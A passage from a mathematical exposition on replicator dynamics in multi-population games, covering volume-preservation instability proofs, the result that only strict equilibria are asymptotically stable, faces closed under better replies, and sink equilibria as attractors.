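In log-ratio coordinates, a set of states moves across the plane at constant speed without changing its size or shape. Suppose it starts as the square where both shares of cooperators lie between 50% and 60%. Each side is then about 0.41 long in log-ratio coordinates, and remains so. After 5 units of time, both shares lie between about 0.7% and 1.0%, and the set's ordinary area has fallen by a factor of about 900. The ordinary area keeps shrinking as the set approaches the corner where everybody defects,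 but the weighted area never changes.

Weibull uses the same game to show what happens to the second proof at the boundary. After the division by P, speeds become infinite there, and states reach the corner in finite time. From the centre of the square, the journey takes 1/12 of a unit. Once a state has left the interior, Liouville's formula no longer applies to the drop it belonged to. (Weibull describes the divergence of the original equations, 2x + 2y − 2, as negative throughout the interior, but it is positive wherever x + y exceeds 1. Ordinary area therefore expands at first if most players cooperate.)

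Small neighbourhoods of a mixed equilibrium in the interior have finite weighted volume, and that volume goes to zero as they shrink to the point. Because the flow preserves weighted volume, it can't carry a set of starting points with positive volume into ever smaller neighbourhoods, which is why the instability theorem holds.

Both proofs also work inside any face with more than one point. The flow on a face follows the replicator equation of the smaller game that remains when we delete the strategies the face leaves out, and the remaining shares define the log-ratios and weight for that face. For example, in the 3×2 game with two mixed equilibria, the flow preserves a weighted area on each rectangular side of the prism. A pure profile is a single point with no log-ratios, so there is no volume to preserve.

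*No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* (2020) shows that follow the regularized leader, a family of learning rules that includes replicator dynamics, preserves volume in the space of payoffs, although ordinary volume in the space of strategies can expand or contract.

### Paired eigenvalues in two-player games

With only two players, the log-ratio equations have more structure than zero divergence. Let z be the list of log-ratios for population 1 and w the list for population 2. Each list drives the other:

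$$\frac{dz}{dt} = F(w), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = G(z).$$

Hofbauer calls such systems bipartite and notes that they also occur outside game theory. Newton's equations of motion are bipartite when forces depend only on positions, because velocity determines the change in position and position determines the change in velocity. A frictionless pendulum is one example. Some predator–prey models are also bipartite, provided that neither predators nor prey compete among themselves.

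At an interior equilibrium, the Jacobian of a bipartite system is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & B \\ C & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where B contains the derivatives of F and C those of G. Suppose that λ is an eigenvalue, with an eigenvector made up of a part p for population 1 and a part q for population 2. Then Bq = λp and Cp = λq. Now reverse the sign of q. Since

$$B(-q) = -\lambda p, \qquad Cp = \lambda q = (-\lambda)(-q),$$

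the vector with parts p and −q is an eigenvector for −λ. The eigenvalues therefore come in pairs λ and −λ. They are the same in the original coordinates, because a smooth change of coordinates doesn't alter the eigenvalues at a rest point.

If some combination of the populations' deviations from equilibrium grows, reversing the deviation in one population gives a combination that shrinks at the same rate, as at the saddle of the coordination game.

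With more strategies, complex eigenvalues can come in fours. Take Rock-Paper-Scissors between two populations, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and ε for each player in a tie. At the equilibrium where all strategies have equal shares, the eigenvalues are

$$\pm\frac{\varepsilon}{3} \pm \frac{i}{\sqrt{3}},$$

with all four combinations of signs. If a tie is worth 0.3, some deviations spiral outwards at a rate of 0.1 and others spiral inwards at the same rate. Making ties cost 0.3 instead gives the same four eigenvalues, so the equilibrium is unstable either way. At ε = 0, the game is zero-sum and all the eigenvalues are imaginary.

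When all the eigenvalues are imaginary, their pairing alone does not show whether the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. The volume argument rules out asymptotic stability because it uses the divergence of the full equation at every state around the equilibrium.

The pairing does not extend to three players. Suppose each of three players chooses heads or tails and earns a point for every other player who makes the same choice. When all three populations are evenly split, the log-ratio Jacobian has zeros on the diagonal and 1/2 everywhere else, so its eigenvalues are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. These eigenvalues don't form pairs, but they still add up to zero, as they must at any interior equilibrium for any number of players.

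## No closed set inside a face is asymptotically stable

The volume argument works for any number of players and strategies, and it covers cycles and other closed sets as well as single equilibria.

Weibull states the theorem for a slightly more general equation, in which each population i has its own constant speed $a_i > 0$:

$$\frac{dx_{ih}}{dt} = a_i\,x_{ih}\,\bigl[u_i(h,x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\bigr].$$

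Let X be a nonempty closed set in the relative interior of a face that has more than one point. Then X is not asymptotically stable, whatever the payoffs and the speeds.

Weibull's wording leaves out the condition that the face has more than one point, but the theorem needs it. Without it, the theorem would imply that no pure profile is asymptotically stable, but Weibull proves that every strict equilibrium is.

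The set also has to be closed. If the definition allowed sets that aren't closed, the interior of the strategy space would be trivially asymptotically stable, because it is a neighbourhood of itself and no path leaves it.

The speeds let one population adapt faster than another, perhaps because its members reconsider their strategies more often. They don't make the theorem harder to prove, because giving population i the speed $a_i$ changes the equation in the same way as multiplying all of player i's payoffs by $a_i$. The equation with speeds is therefore the ordinary replicator equation of a rescaled game with the same equilibria. If the first population in Matching Pennies adapts twice as fast as the second, the paths are still closed curves, but the constant along them is x(1−x)[y(1−y)]². From here on, we can set all speeds to 1.

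Weibull includes the speeds because many imitation rules behave approximately like the replicator equation near an interior rest point, up to a constant that can differ between populations. The theorem does not automatically carry over to those rules, because if the eigenvalues are imaginary, the terms that the approximation drops can decide whether the equilibrium attracts.

### The proof

We first take the case where the face is the whole strategy space, so that X lies in its interior. In log-ratio coordinates, the interior is a Euclidean space and the flow preserves ordinary volume. Because X is closed and doesn't touch the boundary, every share stays above some fixed positive number throughout X. The log-ratios are therefore bounded on X, so X is compact and has finite volume.

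Suppose, for contradiction, that X attracts all paths that start close enough to it. We can then choose a bounded open set B that contains X and from which every path converges to X. The volume of B is finite, and it is larger than the volume of X. (B can't equal X, since a nonempty bounded open set is never closed, and the part of B outside X is open and so has positive volume.) Now let N be the set of all points within a small distance ε of X. As ε goes to zero, the volume of N falls to the volume of X, so for small enough ε

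$$\operatorname{vol}(N) < \operatorname{vol}(B).$$

Every path from B ends up in N for good, but some paths may take much longer than others, and there may be no single time by which all of them have arrived. Let $B_T$ be the set of starting points in B whose paths are in N at time T and at all later times. As T increases, $B_T$ grows, and every point of B belongs to it eventually. Its volume therefore rises towards the volume of B, and for some T

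$$\operatorname{vol}(B_T) > \operatorname{vol}(N).$$

At time T, the flow has carried all of $B_T$ into N without changing its volume. But $B_T$ has a larger volume than N, so it can't fit inside N. This contradiction shows that X does not attract all nearby paths.

For example, in a game with two players and two strategies each, let B be the set of states where every strategy's share is between 40% and 60%, and N the set where every share is between 45% and 55%. In log-ratio coordinates, B has an area of about 0.66 and N an area of about 0.16. Whatever the payoffs, at most about a quarter of the states that start in B, measured by this area, can be in N at any one time.

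This proof uses only attraction. Weibull's proof also uses Lyapunov stability, which guarantees a single time after which the whole neighbourhood stays close to X. The proof here doesn't need that guarantee because it allows for a small set of points that arrive late. Its conclusion is therefore slightly stronger, that a closed set in the interior can't be attracting. This also excludes cases like Weibull's flow around a circle, where a rest point is attracting but not Lyapunov stable.

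A single point has zero volume, so we can make N as small as we like, and the same argument shows that the set of interior states whose paths converge to a given interior equilibrium has zero volume. In the coordination game, for example, the states whose paths converge to the saddle all lie on one curve. If we draw an interior starting state from a continuous distribution, its path therefore has zero probability of converging to a given interior equilibrium.

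Closed sets with positive volume are not asymptotically stable either. In Matching Pennies, the region enclosed by one of the closed curves, including the curve itself, is Lyapunov stable because no path leaves it and states just outside it stay close. But it is not asymptotically stable, because no path enters it.

Hofbauer and Sigmund call a replicator equation permanent if there is one compact set in the interior that every interior path eventually enters and never leaves. Permanence protects all strategies from extinction through small, rare shocks. Some single-population games are permanent, but multi-population replicator dynamics never are when any player has more than one strategy, because the compact set would have to be attracting and no set in the interior is. In Matching Pennies, each path keeps a fixed minimum distance from the boundary, but this distance differs from path to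 path and can be arbitrarily small. A series of shocks can push the populations onto ever larger loops, and the dynamics do not return them to smaller ones.

The proof would also work if the flow expanded volume. Weibull reports that Ritzberger and Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal-Form Games*, extend the theorem to speeds that vary with the state, provided that each population's speed depends only on its own average payoff and never falls as that payoff rises. We can check this by writing the speed as $a_i(u_i)$ and assuming that it is differentiable. In log-ratio coordinates the divergence becomes

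$$\sum_i a_i'(u_i)\sum_h x_{ih}\,\bigl[u_i(h,x_{-i})-u_i(x)\bigr]^2.$$

The inner sum is the variance of payoffs within population i, which can't be negative. So if no speed falls as average payoff rises, volume never shrinks. If speeds do fall, the divergence is negative or zero and the proof fails.

### From the interior to the faces

Many mixed equilibria leave some strategies unused. They lie on the boundary of the strategy space, where some log-ratios are infinite, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly.

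Suppose X lies in the relative interior of a smaller face F. The strategies that F leaves out have zero shares on F, so deleting them from the game doesn't change how the states on F move. X is in the interior of the smaller game's strategy space, so by the proof above, F contains states arbitrarily close to X that X doesn't attract. These are also states of the original game, so X isn't attracting in the original game either.

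The smallest faces to which this applies are edges, where only one player has a choice. The other players' strategies are fixed, so the payoff difference d between that player's two strategies is constant, and the single log-ratio z follows

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = d.$$

If d is not zero, every state between the endpoints moves toward the same end of the edge, and if d is zero, every state stays where it is. The garbage game has its only equilibrium on an edge of the second kind, where only Charlie randomises. He never loses as long as the other two stick to their strategies, so every mix in his population is a rest point. For example, if the share of Charlies who raise their hands moves from 50% to 51%, it stays at 51%.

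### A partly mixed equilibrium in a 3×2 game

The earlier game with three rows and two columns has an equilibrium in which player 1 plays (0, 3/5, 2/5) and player 2 plays (1/3, 2/3). It lies on the rectangular side of the prism where player 1 never plays the first row.

On this side, let x be the share of population 1 that uses the second row and y the share of population 2 that uses the first column. The second row earns 2y + 5(1 − y) and the third earns 6(1 − y), a difference of 3y − 1. The first column earns 2x + 3(1 − x) and the second earns 4x, a difference of 3 − 5x. The equations are therefore

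$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(3y-1), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)(3-5x).$$

When y is above one third, x rises, and once x is above three fifths, y falls. This is the cyclic pattern of Matching Pennies with an off-centre equilibrium. The product

$$x^3(1-x)^2\,y(1-y)^2$$

never changes, and it is largest at the equilibrium, so closed curves surround the equilibrium on this side of the prism. The eigenvalues within the side are ±i√0.8, which gives small loops a period of about 7 units of time.

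Suppose a few members of population 1 now use the first row. At the equilibrium, the first row earns 3 and the other two rows earn 4, so the first row's share shrinks at a rate of about 100% per unit of time. It falls by a factor of about 1,100 during one small loop, too quickly to change the loop's size more than slightly. The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable in the whole prism, but it is not asymptotically stable because a deviation in the proportions of the strategies already in use never dies out.

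In the game's other mixed equilibrium, player 1 plays (2/3, 1/3, 0) and player 2 plays (2/3, 1/3). This equilibrium lies on the side without the third row. There the first row's advantage over the second is 3y − 2, with y as before, and the first column's advantage is 3x − 2, where x is now the share of the first row. An increase in either share raises the advantage of the other population's first strategy, and the equilibrium is a saddle with eigenvalues 2/3 and −2/3. It is therefore not even Lyapunov stable, although the unused third row would again earn 1 less than the rows in use. Selection removes that row at the same rate as it removed the first row at the other equilibrium.

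### Only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable

The theorem leads to the result that a single profile is asymptotically stable under multi-population replicator dynamics if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium.

Suppose first that a profile is a strict equilibrium in which each player i uses the pure strategy $s_i$. Every other strategy then earns less. Payoffs vary continuously with the shares, so there is a δ > 0 such that $s_i$ beats each of player i's other strategies by at least δ in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Let $q_i$ be the share of population i that uses anything other than $s_i$. The strategy $s_i$ then beats its population's average by at least $\delta q_i$, and so

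$$\frac{dq_i}{dt} \le -\delta\,q_i(1-q_i).$$

Let ε < 1/2 be small enough that every state with all $q_i \le \varepsilon$ lies in the neighbourhood. From any such state, each $q_i$ falls at an exponential rate of at least δ/2, so the path stays in this set and converges to the equilibrium. We can choose ε as small as we like, so the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable and attracting.

In the 3×2 game, the strict equilibrium is the first row against the first column. A player loses 1 by switching to the second row, 3 by switching to the third row, and 1 by switching to the second column. Near the equilibrium, the shares of these three strategies shrink at rates of about 1, 3 and 1.

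For the converse, suppose that a profile is asymptotically stable. The profile is a closed set in the relative interior of the face formed by the strategies it uses. The theorem implies that this face must be a single point, so the profile is pure.

It remains to rule out pure profiles that are not strict equilibria. In such a profile, at least one player i has another pure strategy h that earns at least as much as $s_i$ against the others' strategies. Let e be the share of h in population i, and consider the edge along which h replaces $s_i$ while everybody else stays the same. With d ≥ 0 as the payoff advantage of h,

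$$\frac{de}{dt} = d\,e(1-e).$$

If d is positive, h spreads from any positive share, and the profile is not an equilibrium. If d is zero, the profile may be an equilibrium, but every state on the edge is a rest point. Edge states arbitrarily close to the profile therefore never converge to it, so it isn't attracting.

The Entry Deterrence Game has such a tie in the pure equilibrium where no firm enters and every monopolist would fight. If a few monopolists become willing to yield, they earn the same as the others and remain, so the equilibrium is not asymptotically stable. It is still Lyapunov stable, because firms that enter lose money as long as most monopolists would fight. The game's other pure equilibrium, in which firms enter and monopolists yield, is strict and therefore asymptotically stable.

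A non-degenerate game has no such ties, and its asymptotically stable profiles are exactly its pure equilibria. Weibull calls the equivalence "striking", but it also limits how much the dynamics can help in choosing among equilibria, because players could find the strict equilibria by inspecting the payoffs.

### Where the result came from

In 1980, Reinhard Selten proved an earlier, static version of the result for evolutionarily stable strategies (ESSs). An ESS is a strategy that, once common, resists every sufficiently rare alternative. Selten showed that an ESS must be pure if two opponents always have different roles, such as the owner of a territory and an intruder, even if they have incomplete information about each other's roles. His paper was reprinted as Selten (1988), *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*.

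If owners fight with some probability and retreat otherwise, both choices must earn the same at equilibrium. A mutant that always fights as an owner, and otherwise behaves like everyone else, therefore does exactly as well as the rest. Owners never meet owners, so the mutant's payoff doesn't fall as it spreads. An ESS would have to do strictly better than this mutant when it is rare, so the equilibrium is not an ESS. Weibull shows that, in games between several populations, the equilibria that meet even a weak definition of evolutionary stability are exactly the strict ones.

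Selten's theorem does not by itself imply the dynamic one. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that, in a single population, every ESS is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation, but some asymptotically stable states are not ESSs. The absence of a mixed ESS therefore left open whether a mixed equilibrium could attract nearby populations. Volume preservation rules this out, and Hofbauer describes the absence of attractors in the interior as the dynamic equivalent of Selten's result.

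The volume comes from Akin's remark in his 1983 paper with Eshel. Weibull credits the technique of proving instability with Liouville's formula to a 1985 chapter by Erwin Amann and Josef Hofbauer and to Hofbauer and Sigmund's 1988 textbook, *The Theory of Evolution and Dynamical Systems*. For the result that only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable, he cites the textbook together with Ritzberger and Vogelsberger. They began with a system of equations that defines regular equilibria, a class of well-behaved Nash equilibria, and then interpreted that system as an evolutionary process. Weibull's 1995 book gives the theorem in the form stated above, for closed sets and constant speeds.

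In *Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games*, the 1993 working-paper version of their 1995 article, Ritzberger and Weibull describe it as "already known" that, among single profiles, virtually only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable. They say "virtually" because they are considering a wider class of dynamics, which includes a payoff-adjusted replicator equation under which the mixed equilibrium of Matching Pennies is asymptotically stable. Their main result concerns sets that the instability theorem leaves open, namely whole faces of the strategy space, including their boundaries.

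## What can be asymptotically stable: pure profiles and whole faces

In a non-degenerate game, only the pure equilibria are asymptotically stable, but populations do not always converge to one. Many games have no pure equilibrium, and even in games that have one, some paths may never settle, such as those around the cyclic mixed equilibrium of the 3×2 game.

A larger set of profiles can be asymptotically stable even when no single profile is. The instability theorem implies that every such set contains a pure profile.

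### How many equilibria are pure

Suppose we draw the payoffs of a two-player game independently from a continuous distribution. If the players have m and n strategies, a given pure profile is an equilibrium with probability 1/m × 1/n, because each player's payoff there must be the highest available against the other's strategy. There are mn pure profiles, so the average number of pure equilibria is 1, whatever the size of the game.

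When two players have two strategies each, we can draw an arrow along every edge of the square in the direction of the higher payoff. The arrows are independent, and each is equally likely to point either way. They form a cycle in 2 of the 16 patterns, so the chance of no pure equilibrium is 1/8. The chance of two pure equilibria is also 1/8, and the chance of exactly one is 3/4.

In larger games, pure equilibria never share a row or a column, and counting the ways to place k of them gives

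$$P(\text{no pure equilibrium}) = \sum_{k=0}^{\min(m,n)} (-1)^k\, k!\binom{m}{k}\binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{(mn)^k}.$$

This probability is about 21% when each player has three strategies and 33% when each has ten. As m and n grow, the k-th term approaches (−1)ᵏ/k! and the sum approaches 1/e, consistent with the Poisson limit that Collevecchio and colleagues report. Independent payoffs are only a benchmark, though. A potential game, in which a single function rises whenever any player gains by switching, always has a pure equilibrium.

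A generic game with b pure equilibria has at least b − 1 mixed ones. This follows from a result of Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993). *A Bound on the Proportion of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Generic Games* shows that if a generic game has 2α + 1 equilibria, at least α of them are mixed. The reason is that each equilibrium of a generic game has an index of +1 or −1, and these indices add up to 1. Every pure equilibrium has index +1, so at least b − 1 mixed equilibria must have index −1.

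The coordination game, with two pure equilibria and one mixed, meets this bound exactly, but other games exceed it. If two players choose among three options and each earns 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, every nonempty subset of the options gives an equilibrium in which both players play each option in that subset with equal probability. Of these seven equilibria, three are pure and four are mixed, and only the pure ones are asymptotically stable.

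### Every asymptotically stable set contains a pure profile

Let X be a nonempty closed set that is asymptotically stable, and let F be a face of the lowest dimension among those that X meets. Every state on the boundary of F belongs to a face of lower dimension, so X contains no such state. The part of X in F is therefore a closed set contained in the relative interior of F.

Every path that starts in F, close to this part of X, converges to X because X is attracting, and stays in F because faces are invariant. The part of X in F therefore attracts all nearby paths in F. By the instability theorem, this is possible only if F is a single point, and that point is a pure profile in X.

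This argument follows *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, where the result covers all follow-the-regularized-leader rules whose penalty becomes infinitely steep at the boundary. Under these rules, as under the replicator equation, no strategy appears or disappears in finite time.

Disjoint asymptotically stable sets therefore contain different pure profiles, so a game can't have more such sets than pure profiles. Any attractor, however complicated, must also include a state where all members of each population play the same strategy.

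The pure profile need not be an equilibrium. In James Jordan's three-player version of Matching Pennies, the first child wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. If all three show heads, only the third child wants to switch. Then only the second wants to switch, then only the first, and after six switches all three show heads again. *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) shows that the six edges along this route form an asymptotically stable set. None of the six pure profiles in this set is an equilibrium.

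In ordinary Matching Pennies, the only asymptotically stable set is the whole square. Any asymptotically stable set contains a corner, so it attracts some of the paths that go round near the edges. These paths are closed curves, and a path that keeps going round a closed curve can converge to a closed set only if the set already contains the whole curve. The set then also attracts the neighbouring curves, so it must contain them too. Repeating this argument for curves further in shows that the set contains the whole square.

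### Faces closed under better replies

Comparing payoffs at pure profiles is enough to determine whether a face is asymptotically stable. A face is defined by a nonempty subset of each player's pure strategies. These subsets are closed under weakly better replies if, at every pure profile formed from them, any player who switches to a strategy outside their subset earns strictly less. Ritzberger and Weibull proved that a face is asymptotically stable exactly when its subsets are closed in this sense. A single pure profile meets this condition exactly when it is a strict equilibrium.

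The proof extends the one for strict equilibria. Suppose the chosen set is closed, and let h be an unchosen strategy of player i. Averaging over the pure profiles in the face shows that h earns less than population i's average at every state in the face. By continuity, there is a δ > 0 such that every unchosen strategy earns at least δ less than the average throughout some neighbourhood of the face, and so

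$$\frac{dx_{ih}}{dt} \le -\delta\,x_{ih}.$$

If the shares of all unchosen strategies start small enough, they keep shrinking, and the path converges to the face.

The converse uses the same edge argument as for pure profiles. If a player at some pure profile in the face could switch to an unchosen strategy without lowering their payoff, then states on the edge joining the profiles before and after the switch never approach the face, however close to it they start.

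We can apply the criterion to a version of Matching Pennies in which each child may also refuse to show a coin and pay a fine of 2. If only one child refuses, the other gets 0.

| | Heads | Tails | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, −2 |
| **Refuse** | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Refusing always earns at least 1 less than either heads or tails. If p is the share of refusers in one of the populations, this gives

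$$\frac{dp}{dt} \le -p(1-p).$$

The strategy space has four dimensions, and the face where nobody refuses is the familiar square. This square is asymptotically stable and attracts every path that starts with some non-refusers in both populations. The centre of the square is still the game's only equilibrium, but it doesn't attract nearby paths. Suppose 10% of each population refuse at first, the first population's non-refusers are evenly split, and 60% of the second population's non-refusers show heads. The share of refusers falls below 0.1% after about 2.4 units of time, which is less than half a loop. The path then approaches a closed curve on which the shares of heads swing between about 40% and 60%.

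Volume preservation does not prevent the square from attracting nearby trajectories, because the square lies on the boundary of the larger strategy space and its neighbourhoods, like those of a corner, have infinite weighted volume.

The argument depends on refusing being worse than both other strategies, because a strategy that is worse than only one of them may still be a better reply than the other. Suppose that only the second child has a third option, showing tails and paying a fee of 0.5. This always earns 0.5 less than showing tails without the fee, so it disappears in the long run from any state where all strategies are present. But when both children show heads, the second loses 1 and would gain even by switching to tails with the fee, so the set without the fee option is not closed.

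Suppose almost everybody shows heads, one in a thousand members of the second population pays the fee to show tails, and one in a billion shows tails for free. The fee-payers then take over most of the second population long before those who show tails for free displace them. So the square isn't Lyapunov stable, even though it attracts every path from the interior. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, discuss a game with the same property and suggest that predictions may need a weaker notion of convergence in such cases.

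Weibull shows that the criterion for faces holds for all "payoff-positive" dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than their population's average grow and those that earn less shrink. The same faces are therefore asymptotically stable under all of these dynamics, although whether the equilibrium inside a face attracts can depend on the exact equation. Ritzberger and Weibull also prove that every asymptotically stable face contains a set of equilibria that is robust to small changes in payoffs, meaning that any slightly altered game has an equilibrium close to the set.

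Every game has at least one smallest asymptotically stable face, but that face may be the whole strategy space, as it is in Matching Pennies without extra strategies. The criterion then gives no information about which strategies will survive or how common they will be.

### Ties and continua of equilibria

In the Entry Deterrence Game, where payoff ties create a continuum of equilibria, a firm that enters earns 2 if the monopolist yields and 0 if the monopolist fights, while staying out earns 1. The monopolist earns 4 if the firm stays out, 2 by yielding to an entrant and 0 by fighting. Let x be the share of firms that enter and y the share of monopolists who would yield. Then

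$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 2x\,y(1-y).$$

The continuum consists of the states with x = 0 and y ≤ 1/2. If a few firms enter while most monopolists would fight, the entrants lose money and their share falls. Meanwhile, monopolists who fight earn less than those who yield, so y, the share who would yield, rises. The outcome depends on whether the entrants disappear before y reaches one half.

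The ratio (1−x)²/[y(1−y)] is constant along each path in the interior. For y below one half, the path therefore ends in the continuum of equilibria if

$$1-x > 2\sqrt{y(1-y)}.$$

If 5% of firms initially enter and 30% of monopolists would yield, the entrants disappear and the share of yielders settles at about 37%. If 45% would yield, an initial entry rate of just over 0.5% is enough for the populations to reach the strict equilibrium, where all firms enter and all monopolists yield. About 11% of starting states in the square lead to the continuum, and the rest lead to the strict equilibrium.

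Every point of the continuum with y below one half, including the pure equilibrium where every monopolist would fight, is Lyapunov stable but not attracting. The continuum as a set is not Lyapunov stable, because at its endpoint y = 1/2 an arbitrarily small share of entrants pushes y above one half, and entry then spreads. Populations that start well inside the continuum may also leave it in the long run, since random changes among monopolists can carry y towards the endpoint while no firm enters.

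Some continua of equilibria do attract. A strict equilibrium set is a closed set of equilibria that no single player can leave by switching to another best reply. A strict equilibrium is such a set with only one point. The continuum in the Entry Deterrence Game is not a strict equilibrium set because of its endpoint, where half the monopolists would fight. Entering is also a best reply there, but if all firms enter, the profile is no longer an equilibrium.

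Suppose instead that an entrant earns only 0.5 when the monopolist yields. Entering always earns at least 0.5 less than staying out, so every profile without entry is an equilibrium, whatever the monopolists would do. These profiles form an edge of the square, which is a strict equilibrium set. Entrants disappear from any state where some firms stay out, so the edge is asymptotically stable even though no single point on it is.

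Ritzberger and Weibull's criterion also applies to this example. If every profile in a face is an equilibrium, the only weakly better replies at its pure profiles are other best replies, so the face is closed under weakly better replies exactly when it is a strict equilibrium set.

### The graph of better replies

Some asymptotically stable sets, such as the six edges in Jordan's game, are neither single profiles nor single faces. Recent work looks for such sets using the preference graph, whose nodes are the pure profiles. If two profiles differ only in one player's strategy, an arrow points to the one that player prefers. A sink equilibrium is a set of pure profiles that no arrow leaves and in which a path of arrows leads from each profile to every other. In a game without ties, each strict equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with one profile. The six profiles at the ends of the edges in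 Jordan's game form a larger one.

An attractor is an asymptotically stable set that the flow maps onto itself. Every attractor contains a pure profile. If an arrow leads from this profile to a second one, states on the edge between them move towards the second profile, so the attractor must contain it too. Following the arrows eventually leads to a sink equilibrium, so every attractor contains at least one.

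Biggar and Shames (2022) showed in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* that an attractor also contains the sink equilibrium's "content", the union of all faces whose corners all belong to the equilibrium. One proof uses the instability theorem with time running backwards. Suppose an attractor contains the boundary of a face but not the whole face. Then some states in the face don't converge to the attractor. If they all did, the flow would squeeze the face into every neighbourhood of the attractor, which is impossible because the flow maps the face onto itself. The states that don't converge form a closed set in the relative interior of the face. Reversing time has the same effect as reversing the sign of every payoff, and it makes this set asymptotically stable, which the theorem rules out.

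Biggar and Shames conjectured that sink equilibria correspond one to one with minimal attractors, which are attractors that contain no smaller attractor. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) shows that this holds for two-player zero-sum games, each of which has a single attractor, the content of its only sink equilibrium. Two zero-sum games with the same arrows therefore have the same attractor, even if their payoffs differ in size.

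Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved the conjecture for general games. One of their counterexamples contains a small game in which three players choose A or B, and all earn 1 if an odd number of them choose B and nothing otherwise. From the profile where all choose A, each player gains by switching alone. Once one has switched, nobody wants to move, so the arrows never lead to the profile where all choose B. But if B has the same share w in all three populations, then

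$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w(1-w)(1-2w)^2.$$

The share w rises towards one half if it starts small but positive, and towards 1 if it starts just above one half. An attractor that contains the all-A profile must therefore contain the halfway state, and so also the all-B profile. Biggar and Papadimitriou add strategies that put these two profiles in different sink equilibria, and the same attractor then contains both.

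A sink equilibrium's content can also fail to attract because of the size of payoffs, which the arrows don't show. Abbadi and colleagues construct a game with three players and two strategies each, where seven of the eight pure profiles form a sink equilibrium. Its content is three sides of a cube. Near the middle of the top side, the third player gains by moving down into the cube before the other two players have moved to another of the three sides. Paths that start close to the content can therefore move far away from it.

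To decide when a set does attract, Abbadi and colleagues add up the players' gains. For a pure profile s in a set H and a pure profile r outside it, define

$$\Phi(s,r) = \sum_i \bigl[u_i(r_i,s_{-i})-u_i(s)\bigr].$$

Each term is what player i would gain at s by switching alone to the strategy they use in r. The probability of a pure profile is the product of its strategies' shares, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. If $P_r$ is the probability of r, the replicator equation gives

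$$\frac{dP_r}{dt} = P_r\sum_s P_s\,\Phi(s,r),$$

where the sum runs over all pure profiles. If Φ(s, r) is never positive for s in H and r outside it, the profiles in H can't raise the total probability of the profiles outside. The outside profiles can still help each other, but close to the content of H they have little weight. Abbadi and colleagues prove that if H is also closed under weakly better replies, its content is an attractor.

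In Jordan's game, the two profiles outside the cycle are heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–tails. Suppose each child wins or loses 1 each time. From the profile where all show heads, moving towards heads–tails–heads would lower the second child's payoff by 2. Moving towards tails–heads–tails would lower the first child's payoff by 2 and raise the third child's by 2, for a total of zero. The other five profiles on the cycle give the same totals, so the condition holds. Another result for cycles needs only the arrows. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves that the edges of a cycle with more than four profiles form an attractor whenever the cycle is a sink equilibrium. A cycle of four profiles, as in ordinary Matching Pennies, includes every corner of a two-dimensional face, and the attractor is then the whole face.

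The graph's prediction is simplest for weakly acyclic games, where every pure profile has a sequence of better replies leading to a pure equilibrium. Abbadi and colleagues show that if such a game has no ties, its minimal attractors are exactly its strict equilibria. They also cite a finding that games with many players and few strategies are almost always weakly acyclic if they have a pure equilibrium, and suggest that this helps explain why learning often works well in these games.

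That explanation is incomplete, because a minimal attractor need not attract most starting states. *Preference graphs* (2025), a survey of this work, likewise describes sink equilibria as appearing to govern long-run behaviour under the replicator equation. The 3×2 game has no ties and is weakly acyclic, and its strict equilibrium is its only sink equilibrium and only minimal attractor. Yet from a set of starting states with positive volume, populations circle the partly mixed equilibrium and never reach the strict one.

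## How play moves around a mixed equilibrium

When both players have two strategies, paths near an isolated interior equilibrium either form closed curves around it or, if it is a saddle, pass by it. With three strategies each, the strategy space has four dimensions, and a path can also wind around the equilibrium forever without closing, drift away from it over a very long time, or move chaotically. Zero-sum games are the best understood because they have a constant of motion whatever the number of strategies.

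### Zero-sum games

Let A be player 1's payoff matrix in a two-player zero-sum game, so that player 2's payoffs are −A, and let x and y be the shares in the two populations. Suppose the game has an equilibrium (p, q) in which both players use all their strategies, and let v be player 1's payoff there. Define

$$S = \sum_i p_i \ln x_i + \sum_j q_j \ln y_j.$$

The logarithm of a share changes at the share's growth rate, so the first sum changes at the rate p·Ay − x·Ay and the second at the rate x·Ay − x·Aq. Against p, all of player 2's strategies do equally well, so player 1 earns v whatever player 2 does, and p·Ay = v. In the same way, x·Aq = v. Therefore

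$$\frac{dS}{dt} = (v - x\cdot Ay) + (x\cdot Ay - v) = 0.$$

While population 1 earns more than v, the first sum falls and the second rises by the same amount, so population 1 moves away from p as population 2 moves towards q.

S is strictly concave, peaks at the equilibrium and falls to minus infinity at the boundary. The equilibrium is therefore Lyapunov stable, by the same argument as in Matching Pennies, where S is half the logarithm of the product V.

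The result also covers rescaled zero-sum games. These are games that become zero-sum if we multiply one player's payoffs by a positive number and add amounts to each player's payoffs that depend only on the opponent's strategy. If player 1's payoffs need the factor k, the constant is

$$k\sum_i p_i \ln x_i + \sum_j q_j \ln y_j.$$

Dawkins' battle of the sexes is such a game, with k = 2/3. Multiplying its constant by 12 gives the logarithm of x⁵(1−x)³y¹⁰(1−y)², the product found earlier. Alishah and Duarte show that a game with any number of players has a constant of the same kind if it consists of zero-sum games between pairs of players and has an interior equilibrium.

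### Almost every path returns

In a four-dimensional strategy space, the states with a given value of S form a three-dimensional surface, so a constant S doesn't force paths to close. But the flow also preserves volume and its paths stay bounded, so by Poincaré's recurrence theorem almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

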